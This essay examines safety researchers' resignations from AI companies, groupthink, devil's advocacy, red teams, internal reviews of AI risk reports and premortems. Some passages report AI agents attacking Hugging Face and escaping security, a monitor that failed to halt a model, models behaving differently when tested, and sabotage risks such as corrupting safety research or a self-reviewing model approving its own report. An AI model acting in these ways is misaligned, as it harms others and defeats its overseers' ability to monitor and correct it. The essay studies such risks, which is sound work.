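Miles Brundage led an OpenAI team that thought about policies for the company and for society (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). When he left in October 2024, he said he would have more impact outside the industry, where he could publish freely and be more independent. OpenAI offered to support his work. Some observers linked the timing to the company's plans to restructure as a for-profit business, but that wasn't the reason he gave. He has continued to speak out since leaving, arguing for outside audits of AI companies.

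Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 for a similar reason. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he says he was joining METR to show that independent checks on AI companies are possible. He thinks that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, and that politicians won't restrain progress they can't see. He also thinks competition makes every company underinvest in safety. Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but he thinks this was partly luck.

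Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September, had been a builder. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his resignation post, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but they believed no one else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

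Coxon objected to the race rather than to any particular release, so better testing at Anthropic wouldn't have resolved his concern. He wanted American companies to agree on a slower pace, and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Executives at both companies have disputed that safety and capability inherently conflict. They say that more powerful models seem better at following users' intentions most of the time, although the consequences can be worse when the models don't (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Amodei also called for the industry to slow down that month, and Altman backed him. Coxon's view on the need for a slower pace was therefore closer to those of the heads of the two companies he had left than his post might suggest, though agreeing in public that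 everyone should slow down is much easier than slowing down.

### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. On 3 October 2026 he published an essay in *The Atlantic* titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he criticised the company's reliance on iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successive models to the public and correcting problems that emerge in use.

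OpenAI has defended this approach for years. It argues that no laboratory can predict all the good and bad uses of a new model, so a company has to learn from real use. It also argues that regular releases let it find faults while models are still fairly weak, and give society time to adapt. The record of AI forecasting supports the first point, and so does the 2025 update whose sycophancy OpenAI's tests missed.

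Robinson objects to trial and error because it makes failures inevitable, and those failures do more damage as models become more capable, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He traces the approach to the optimistic belief that people can fix problems once they appear. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he fears this approach will stop working once AI agents can operate on their own. He asks readers to imagine agents that behave like ransomware gangs, never sleep, and lock hospitals out of their computers.

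The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 gives a longer account of the essay in *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*. Robinson's main evidence is that OpenAI strengthened its security after its agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer, but its defences soon failed again. A monitoring system raised an alarm but didn't shut the model down, and staff stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours later. He also doubts that good test scores are reassuring, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently afterwards.

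Whether trial and error becomes more dangerous over time depends on whether a company learns faster than the stakes rise. Suppose the first model in a series has a 10% chance of a failure that would cost 10 units, an expected loss of 1 unit. Each release teaches the company enough to halve the next model's chance of failure, but each new model can do three times as much damage. For the fifth model, the chance of failure is 0.625% and the cost is 810 units, so the expected loss is

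0.00625 × 810 ≈ 5.1 units.

The fifth model is one-sixteenth as likely to fail as the first, but its expected loss is about five times as large. Robinson could be right about the danger even if OpenAI is right that it learns a lot from each release.

The same example also shows why OpenAI values that learning. If the company had built the same five models without learning anything, the chance of failure would still be 10% and the expected loss would be 81 units. Keeping models from the public while making them more powerful could be worse than releasing them. To reduce the risk, a company has to slow the growth in capability or find a way to learn that doesn't depend on things going wrong. Robinson wants some of both. He would have AI companies borrow methods from industries such as nuclear power, and hold off on building much stronger models until they have developed a science of making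 models act safely when nobody is watching.

Trial and error also works only if people can recover from their errors. Robinson quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, on the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future.

The essay is less convincing as a case against releasing models to the public, because its main examples happened during testing and training, and delaying a product launch would not have prevented them. They are better evidence against a broader habit of fixing dangers after they appear. OpenAI's defence doesn't cover these failures, because the need to learn from users can't justify an attack on a company that never agreed to take part in a test.

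华尔街见闻 reported mixed reactions from people who knew OpenAI well. Brundage said that iterative deployment may have made sense in the days of GPT-3, but that the industry was now rushing towards extinction-level risks. A popular commentator who posts as "roon" told him he had nothing to regret, because the approach had been a huge success. They may both be right, since the method could have worked well for weak models and still be wrong for strong ones. Joshua Achiam, who had worked at OpenAI for almost nine years, agreed with Robinson that safety practices that were good enough a year earlier could no longer prevent serious accidents. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, said that aviation had time to learn from its accidents at a slower pace, and that AI does not.

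OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that the company also said it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. Much of that fits Robinson's description, since OpenAI had tightened its security after its agents broke out. OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra five days before the essay appeared is a better answer, because the company acted on test results before any customer had used the model.

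### Three dismissals

Two days before Robinson's essay, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The dispute was partly about confidentiality. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, and that the case involved work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI. All three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust", while they accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety.

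Both sides could be partly right. An AI company has good reasons to protect some information, such as how to get past a model's safeguards, and an employee may break a confidentiality rule because they think outsiders need to know about a danger. People outside the company can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the researchers shared and with whom.

Other employees will still draw conclusions from these cases. If they aren't sure which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired, they may say less than the rules allow. A company can reduce this effect by giving staff a protected way to raise concerns and stating clearly what they may tell outside testers. Otherwise speaking up becomes riskier, and people who are worried about a model have more reason to keep quiet or resign.

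### Who remains

Departures change a company even if no manager changes their mind. Imagine a company of 100 people, 30 of them cautious. If 40% of the cautious people leave and 10% of the others do, 18 cautious people and 63 others remain. The cautious share has fallen from 30% to

18 / (18 + 63) ≈ 22%.

Hiring only partly reverses this. If the company replaces the 19 people who left and 30% of the recruits are cautious, the cautious share rises only to about 24%. To return to 30%, 12 of the 19 recruits would have to be cautious. If people kept leaving at the same rates every year, the cautious share would eventually settle just below 10%, even with 30% of recruits being cautious.

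A smaller share of cautious people also makes it more likely that nobody in a meeting will object. If five people chosen at random attend a launch meeting, the chance that at least one of them is cautious is 83% when the share is 30%, 72% when it is 22%, and about 40% when it is 10%. Attendees aren't really chosen at random, and a company can require someone from the safety team to attend. But that person will have fewer allies and may find it harder to persuade the others that a worry is reasonable.

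The closest thing to real figures is an estimate from Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. In August that year, he told Fortune (2024) that, because of resignations, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term safety of very capable AI remained.

His count covers people in one kind of job, not everyone who was cautious, and some of them may have left for other reasons, as Schulman said he had. OpenAI was also growing quickly. If it had doubled from 750 to 1,500 employees over the same period, these researchers would have fallen from 4% of the staff to about 1%. Even if none of them had left, their share would have fallen to 2%. A company that hires builders much faster than it hires people to check their work can therefore become less cautious without anyone resigning.

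The same process can make a company too timid. When Shazeer and De Freitas left Google, the company lost the people who had most wanted to release its chatbot. If a company keeps losing its boldest builders, the remaining managers may mistake their own caution for good judgement because fewer colleagues will challenge it.

### What resignation letters leave out

Public resignations are a poor sample of what employees think. People who leave for a better salary or a shorter commute seldom write essays about it, and newspapers wouldn't publish those essays. Someone who leaves because a company is too slow usually starts another company rather than publishing a warning. Counting public resignation letters will therefore exaggerate the share of departures that are about safety.

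Some serious complaints never become public. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Those who refused, as Kokotajlo did, risked losing their shares in the company. After journalists reported the terms, Altman said he was embarrassed by them, and OpenAI released former employees from the agreements. Money may still discourage criticism. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, which gave staff who owned shares a reason not to damage the price.

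华尔街见闻 reports that Robinson disclosed hiring a public relations firm to deal with the attention, while some people were describing the resignations as an organised campaign for regulation. Hiring the firm is a reason to check his account of events, but it has no bearing on whether failures grow with capability.

Letters are better evidence about particular facts than about general opinion. Leike knew whether his team was short of computing power, and Robinson knew how OpenAI prepared its safety reports. Neither could speak for all of his colleagues. To find out how common their views are, an independent organisation could give the same anonymous survey to everyone who leaves and to a random sample of those who stay.

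### Whether to stay

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) argues that the companies' safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio says that for years he played down the risks of his research because he loved the work, and that he assumed someone would find a solution in time. He now calls this motivated reasoning.

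Bengio concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all that people inside have far more information and resources than the public. He also has an interest in the outcome, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safe AI, and his letter says that organisations like it need more people. That is a reason to discount his argument a little, though it may still be right, just as readers would discount an argument for staying if it came from a company that needs staff.

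Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic and has stayed, although he agrees with much of what Coxon said. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior employees are, the more worried they tend to be. Employees can criticise a company in public without leaving, and their warnings can carry more weight because they still see the evidence every day.

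A high estimate of the danger can't decide the question, because what matters is how much difference a person makes by staying. Consider a safety researcher whose work would lower the chance of catastrophe by 10 in a million, but would also help her company ship sooner, raising the chance by 4 in a million. If she left, her replacement would achieve half as much of both. By staying, she lowers the risk by

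0.5 × (10 − 4) = 3 in a million.

If she could lower the risk by 2 in a million at an outside organisation, she should stay at the company, where her work lowers it by a net 5 in a million. But if her work speeds up the company enough to raise the risk by 8 in a million instead of 4, staying lowers it by only 1 in a million, and she should leave. Both answers hold whether she thinks the overall risk is 1% or 20%. Hubinger and Bengio could therefore agree about the danger and still disagree about where a researcher should work.

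No one can measure such small effects, so people have to guess, and they may guess in favour of keeping the job they have. Coxon described former colleagues as almost resigned to the race, accepting that it would happen anyway and concentrating on making their own work as safe as possible. Hirschman had seen a similar problem in organisations whose failures harm everyone. A parent who moves a child out of a bad school escapes its teaching, but a researcher who leaves an AI company is still exposed to whatever it builds. That is a good reason to stay and argue. However, the worse the company becomes, the more important it seems to stay and prevent something even worse, so a researcher who reasons this way may never leave. Researchers could protect themselves by deciding early what would make them leave and telling a friend outside the company.

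The calculation also changes if many people act together. A company can replace one safety researcher but would struggle to replace all of them at once. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Altman, and he was back within days. Safety staff alone have less bargaining power, because a company can ship a model more easily without them than without its engineers. They would have more if builders joined them. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, though they didn't threaten to resign.

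## Do devil's advocates and red teams change decisions?

The people most likely to object to a release may have left the company or learned to keep quiet. A manager can assign the job of objecting to a red team or to a devil's advocate, who argues against a proposal whatever they believe.

### Groupthink

In April 1961 about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who advised President Kennedy, had opposed the plan in private memos but said little in the meetings about it. The president's brother Robert had told him to stop pressing the point because the president had made up his mind.

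The psychologist Irving Janis used the Bay of Pigs invasion as a central example in his 1972 book *Victims of Groupthink*. He argued that members of a close-knit group can value agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives. Each person keeps their doubts to themselves, the others take the silence for agreement, and the next person with doubts feels more alone. Janis expected this mostly in groups that were under stress, cut off from outsiders and led by someone who announced a preference early.

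If six of ten advisers doubt a plan but each will speak only after someone else has, all six stay silent and the meeting looks unanimous. Janis's remedies included outside experts, leaders who keep their preferences to themselves at first, and at least one devil's advocate at every meeting. A single appointed critic might be enough to get all six doubters talking.

Janis chose his cases knowing how they had turned out, so he could easily have seen groupthink in the failures and missed it in the successes. Later research supports his advice about leaders better than his claim about close-knit groups. In 1977 Matie Flowers trained some team leaders to invite discussion and others to push their own solution early. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but closeness made little difference. Philip Tetlock and colleagues coded historical decisions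 in 1992 and found that poor procedures were associated with the symptoms of groupthink, while closeness and stress were not. A 1994 meta-analysis by Brian Mullen and colleagues suggests that closeness has mixed effects, because groups tended to decide worse when their members liked one another and better when they shared a commitment to the task.

Even the Bay of Pigs may not be a good example of groupthink. Roderick Kramer re-examined the case in 1998 using records that Janis hadn't seen, and concluded that Kennedy's political calculations mattered more than pressure within the group. Cancelling an invasion that the previous administration had planned would have made him look weak. A devil's advocate can help a leader who hasn't heard the objections, but is less useful to one who has heard them and has other reasons to go ahead.

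### Experiments on assigned opposition

The first devil's advocates were officials of the Catholic Church who argued against candidates for sainthood. The writer Ozan Varol (2018) tells this history and concludes that the technique doesn't work in modern organisations. Experimental results are more favourable, at least when the technique is compared with having no organised opposition.

In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three procedures for small groups of MBA students recommending a strategy for a company in a business case. In the devil's advocacy groups, half the members proposed a plan and listed its assumptions. The other half criticised it, and the group revised the plan until both halves could accept it. In the dialectical inquiry groups, the other half instead built a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two halves debated. The remaining groups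 talked until they reached a consensus.

Judges rated the recommendations and assumptions of both kinds of conflict group, devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, above those of the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to work together again. That matters to a company whose staff have to carry out the decision and then make another one. Schweiger and colleagues ran a similar experiment with managers in 1989. The conflict groups again did better, and groups took less time as they gained practice.

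The evidence is less clear on which form of conflict is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task with no single right answer in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*. This time the devil's advocacy groups produced the better assumptions, though they took longer to finish. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk compared both procedures with giving the decision-maker one expert's recommendation. Devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the expert's advice alone, but dialectical inquiry did not reliably do so. A company that wants opposition probably doesn't need to develop a complete rival plan.

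In most of these experiments, nobody carried out the plans. "Better" usually means that judges preferred the reasoning, which is weaker evidence than a plan that worked.

### Why real dissent works better

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether it matters that a critic believes the criticism. In an experiment described in Spirituality & Health (2018), each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and read arguments that the researchers had written in advance but presented as those of three other people. Two of these people always agreed with the participant that the award should be low. The third either agreed too or argued for a high award. Participants who read the opposing arguments learned either that the person believed them or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, but the arguments were the same in both cases.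 Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted them and separated the participants' own thoughts from paraphrases of other people's comments or the case material.

The devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more reasons for the view they already held, while real dissent did more to get them thinking in new ways.

Participants may have been distracted by wondering what the devil's advocate really thought, so *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested three versions of the role. Participants knew that the devil's advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or didn't know either way. This time the researchers measured how many solutions people produced and how good they were. The real dissenter did better than all three devil's advocates, so assigning the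 role seems to have weakened the argument even when the critic believed it.

In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending to disagree. A real dissenter can respond, concede or refuse to, and others have to work out why their colleague disagrees.

People also have a good reason to give a role-player's words less weight. Suppose a team thinks there is a 20% chance that its plan has a serious flaw. One colleague objects to 60% of flawed plans and 10% of sound ones. If she objects to this one, the chance of a flaw rises to

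(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%.

A devil's advocate objects to every plan, so the estimated chance should stay at 20% unless the quality of the arguments gives a reason to change it.

Weak arguments from a devil's advocate can also make a team more confident. If a hard-working critic finds a strong objection to 70% of flawed plans and 20% of sound ones, and this time finds only weak ones, the chance of a flaw falls to

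(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 9%.

The team is right to feel reassured if the critic really tried. If the critic made little effort and would have found no flaw in any plan, the chance of a flaw is still 20%. The meeting may feel the same in both cases, and everyone leaves believing the plan has survived a challenge.

Groups whose members all favour the same option tend to seek out information that supports it. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) studied this bias in 201 employees and managers, who worked in groups of three. They found that including a member who really preferred another option reduced the bias more than using a devil's advocate did.

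Dissent can help even when the dissenter is wrong. In an experiment with 135 groups of three, members had to combine what they knew to identify the best of four job candidates. Groups that began in agreement on a worse candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that began with a disagreement found the best one more often, even when nobody had started with the right answer, mainly because they discussed the candidates more intensively. The task had a correct answer, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of the groups' reasoning.

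These findings are compatible with Schweiger's. Nemeth gave the role-player and the real dissenter identical arguments, so her experiments measured how people respond to an objection once they hear it. In Schweiger's groups, half the members acted as critics and had to find the objections themselves, so they looked for faults that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. An assigned critic may therefore be useful for finding problems but poor at persuading people to take them seriously.

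Before a launch meeting, a company could ask everyone to write down privately whether they would release the model and how sure they are. It could then give the person with the most doubt time to prepare and present the case against release. If nobody has doubts, a manager could assign someone to look for problems and bring specific evidence that others can check, since a speech will carry little weight.

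Managers can also ask the whole group to act as critics. In an experiment in the United States and France, groups told to debate and even criticise ideas generally came up with more of them than groups given the usual brainstorming rule against criticism. In a premortem, everyone on a team criticises the plan by assuming that it has failed and explaining why. Individuals can do something similar alone. In a review by Fasolo and colleagues, the thinking strategy that researchers had tested most often in training was to generate arguments against one's own first belief. In one experiment, this corrected managers' tendency to keep performance ratings close to an initial number. But 23 of the 32 training and feedback experiments in the review took place in laboratories, where participants' answers didn't affect their bonuses.

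### Attacking a system or contesting a judgement

People use "red team" for two different jobs. One is to attack a system, for instance by trying to break into a company's network. If the team gets in, it has proved that the network is vulnerable, and engineers can repeat the attack, fix the weakness and test the system again. Failure to get in is weaker evidence, since a better team might succeed.

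Other red teams contest a plan or a judgement, such as an estimate of an enemy's strength or a conclusion that a model is safe to release. They have no clear proof of success comparable to a successful break-in. They may argue brilliantly for a false conclusion, and it can take years for anyone to find out that it was false.

The CIA learned this after 1976, when outside critics complained that its yearly estimates understated the threat from Soviet nuclear forces. George H. W. Bush, then the agency's director, let panels of outsiders study the same secret evidence and write competing assessments. The agency's analysts became known as Team A and the outsiders as Team B. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the panel that attracted the most attention, which examined Soviet intentions. Most of its members already thought the Soviet Union was more dangerous than the CIA did.

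Pipes's panel made one criticism useful to any analyst, that the CIA too readily assumed Soviet leaders thought like Americans. But it also concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, and it greatly overestimated some Soviet forces. It expected about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when the Soviet Union had about 235. It found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a new way to detect submarines without listening for them, but suggested that the navy might have deployed one secretly. This reasoning would make any threat impossible to disprove, because it treats a lack of evidence as a sign that the threat exists.

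The critics had some reason for suspicion, because the CIA had underestimated the growth of the Soviet missile force in the 1960s. But a later internal review found that the agency's estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how quickly Soviet forces would modernise. Team B was therefore pushing for a higher estimate when the existing one was already too high.

The CIA's 1976 estimate was gloomier than earlier ones, though people still dispute how much of the change Team B caused. Leaks to the press also gave Team B's conclusions a public influence they would not have had if the exercise had stayed internal. In 1978 the Senate's intelligence committee criticised the panel for representing only one part of the range of opinion.

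Pipes and his colleagues believed what they argued, so by Nemeth's standard they were authentic dissenters, and they probably made the CIA think harder. But authentic dissenters can still be wrong. The CIA could have appointed another panel that suspected the estimates were too high, and asked every team for numerical forecasts to be scored later. An AI company that asks people worried about a launch to argue against it could take the same precautions, for instance by asking someone else to argue that the company is being too cautious.

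### Who argues against a risk report?

Most red teaming at AI companies tests a system, as OpenAI's red teamers did with GPT-4o. A red team might find 50 faults and the company might fix 45 of them, with nobody assigned to argue that the other five are a reason to wait. Brundage and colleagues argue that testing models in isolation isn't enough to check a company's safety claims, partly because a model can do harm before the public uses it. They want outside auditors to also examine how companies make decisions about safety.

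Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team is responsible for contesting the company's judgements and spotting where it may be making a mistake about safety. In a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the team's leader linked this work to an internal review requirement in the company's safety framework.

In 2025 the team reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial version of the reports that Anthropic now publishes about the risks of its models. The report examined whether Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, for example by corrupting safety research or the training data of future models, and judged the risk "very low" but not negligible. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review. They could see the passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic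 asked their team whether it had been right to remove them. According to another talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the team also checked the report's facts and did its own analysis of many of the results.

The reviewers accepted the conclusion about the level of risk but disputed some of the framing and doubted parts of the argument and evidence. Bowman and colleagues agreed with most of the criticism. They thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for a consensus. They released the internal review alongside their report, so readers could see the criticism in the critics' own words, which is rare for an internal dispute at an AI company.

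The exercise led to some changes. Bowman and colleagues substantially revised their account of how a model might cause harm. Anthropic also changed its training, partly to make models' written reasoning easier to monitor and more faithful to how they reached their answers. Bowman and colleagues credited these changes to the drafting of the report and to review by both the internal team and METR, so outsiders can't tell how much the internal team achieved by itself. METR's questions exposed at least one problem the company had missed, a misunderstanding among Anthropic's staff about whether training had discouraged models from revealing harmful reasoning.

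METR also agreed with the conclusion, but not fully independently, because Anthropic had given it an unredacted draft of the internal team's review to help with its own. When Anthropic prepared a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, METR (2026) again saw a draft of the internal review. Sharing the draft saves time and helps outside reviewers ask better questions, but it also makes it easier for both groups to overlook the same thing. A company could keep these benefits and reduce that risk by having the outside reviewers write down their initial view before they read the draft.

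The 2025 review didn't test whether internal critics can stop a release. Claude Opus 4 had been on sale for months when the reviewers received the main draft of the report in August, and Anthropic's rules didn't yet require the report. After the reviews, Anthropic edited the report to describe the existing situation more clearly but added no new safeguards to it (Anthropic, 2025). Before publishing it in October, the company released two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and the report's argument didn't straightforwardly apply to either.

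The report did list work that would reduce the risk further. For example, Anthropic thought that automatically monitoring most internal use of its models, with the power to interrupt the models in rare cases, could cut the risk more than tenfold. A list like this makes it easier to check later whether a review led to any changes.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now requires staff who draft a risk report to ask colleagues for comprehensive feedback, especially on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the feedback with the report and decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. They must then share the feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted final report, which gives people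 who were not appointed as critics a chance to object.

Under these rules, reviewers look for weaknesses in a document, which is a narrower task than arguing that a release is a mistake. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, not with every model, though it promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. A reviewer could think a report is well argued and still believe the company should wait. Anthropic could cover that case by also asking reviewers whether they would go ahead with the company's current plans.

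Critics who accept a report's overall conclusion may still disagree with an important part of it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the August 2026 report that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low. But METR also concluded that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The final risk rating doesn't show this disagreement, which matters because an early warning is meant to prompt action while the risk is still low.

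In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating to reflect its uncertainty. The incidents seem to have led Anthropic to change the rating when criticism of its arguments had not.

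Anthropic also asked an AI model, Claude Mythos 5, to review that report, and gave it access to internal messages, documents and code. Mythos 5 was one of the models whose risks the report covered, and a model with hidden aims would have a reason to approve, so its approval is weak evidence that the report is right. Its criticisms could still be valuable, because staff can check for themselves whether a specific error it reports is real.

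## Do premortems make plans or forecasts better?

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem so that a plan's own supporters would look for its faults, starting with the project manager.

### Klein's procedure

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes an exercise that begins once the team knows the plan. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone then spends a few minutes independently writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally keep to themselves to avoid offending someone. The project manager reads out one reason, and the others take turns adding a different one until all the reasons have been recorded. After the meeting, the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

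Contractors at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina have used a more detailed version of the premortem since shortly after Klein's article came out. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, published by EFCOG, a group of US energy department contractors, recommends inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project. Nobody may talk during the writing, which can last 20 minutes, so the most vocal people can't steer the others. The team then works out a response to each risk, and each person marks the three risks that worry them most. The contractors hold the exercise early, before the team has committed itself, because naming a risk at that stage feels less like blaming a colleague.

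Klein thinks a premortem works better than asking what might go wrong because people find more explanations for a failure they treat as certain. He also thinks they can voice doubts without seeming disloyal, because the leader has asked everyone to explain the failure. In one of his examples, a man who had said nothing during a long meeting about military planning software pointed out in the premortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers had already built a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

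Klein demonstrated people's reluctance to voice criticism at a class in 2022 by giving participants time to read the agenda and then asking for comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott (2023), who was there, had noticed oddities in the order of events. In a premortem Klein had led two decades earlier, McDermott had felt pressure to say something insightful to show that she belonged. The wish to impress can keep people quiet in an ordinary meeting and prompt them to criticise in a premortem, though it may also lead them to favour clever explanations over likely ones.

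### The 30% claim

Klein's article misdescribes the one study it cites. It says that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins points out in *The premortem* that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people gave about 30% more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. The researchers didn't assess the quality of the reasons, so a team that thinks of thirteen reasons instead of ten may not have found any more correct ones.

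Other writers have repeated the mistake, sometimes in a stronger form. A health paper, *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, credits the 1989 study with a 30% gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes, but the study never tested the premortem as a forecasting method.

The study does support part of Klein's design. People explained events at greater length and with more specific episodes when the events were presented as certain, and certainty mattered more than whether the event was in the past or the future. A leader should therefore say that the project has failed, rather than that it might fail.

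### More reasons

Whether a premortem produces more reasons depends on what it is compared with. At Michigan Technological University, 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, and those who did a premortem gave about as many reasons as those who imagined a worst-case scenario. In another experiment there, 82 people evaluated a complex, unfamiliar plan, and those who did a premortem gave more.

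Savannah River's records show that working teams can produce long lists of risks quickly. Teams there identified 1,232 risks in 39 premortems of about three hours each, an average of 32 per premortem. When teams went on to compile a full risk register, 313 of the 425 entries (74%) came from the premortem and the rest from a later review of each part of the project.

EFCOG concluded that the premortem finds risks far more efficiently than other methods, but the 74% figure is weak support for this because the premortem always came first. Suppose a project has 100 risks and two equally good methods are used in turn, each finding 70% of the remaining risks. The first finds 70 and the second finds 21 of the other 30, so the first accounts for 70 of the 91 risks found, or 77%. The records also can't show how many of the risks were real. The contractors rated 81% of the premortem's risks moderate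 or low.

People can explain almost any failure once they assume it has happened, so a long list of reasons from a premortem doesn't show that a plan is bad. A team learns more by checking each reason.

### Less confidence

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

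That recovery could mean the students had improved the plan, or only that they felt better after writing down an answer to each problem. Other research gives some reason to worry about the second. Jørgensen's *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism* describes four experiments with software professionals on whether looking for more risks makes their estimates less realistic. According to an abstract quoted in phgrid's *Interesting article on risk management in software development* (2009), the results implied that it does in some situations. Someone who has listed many risks may feel in control of the project without having reduced any of them.

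Still, the drop in confidence has appeared in several experiments. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott had 53 students evaluate a university's response to a security breach. Confidence fell more among those who imagined the plan had failed than among those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, those who did the exercise in groups lost no more confidence than those who did it alone, though a sample that small could easily miss a difference.

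The largest test is Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer's *Problems with Premortems*, with 2,345 participants across four studies. People predicted basketball play-offs or fantasy football results, set a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Some then did a premortem, in which they imagined doing badly and explained why. Others imagined doing well, imagined a result without being told whether it was good or bad, or did nothing. The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success.

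Lower confidence is an improvement only if confidence was too high. Suppose one team is 90% confident in each of its launches and 70% of them succeed. A premortem that lowers its confidence by 15 points, to 75%, makes it nearly right. Another team is 70% confident and also succeeds 70% of the time. The same drop would leave that team 55% confident, and it might hold back products that were ready. Ideally, a premortem would lower confidence in bad plans but not in good ones, but an experiment in which everyone evaluates the same plan can't show whether it does.

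### Better plans

The best evidence that premortems find real problems comes from Gallop and Bischoff (2016), which Collins describes in detail. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had exploded only on contact, and to recommend changes.

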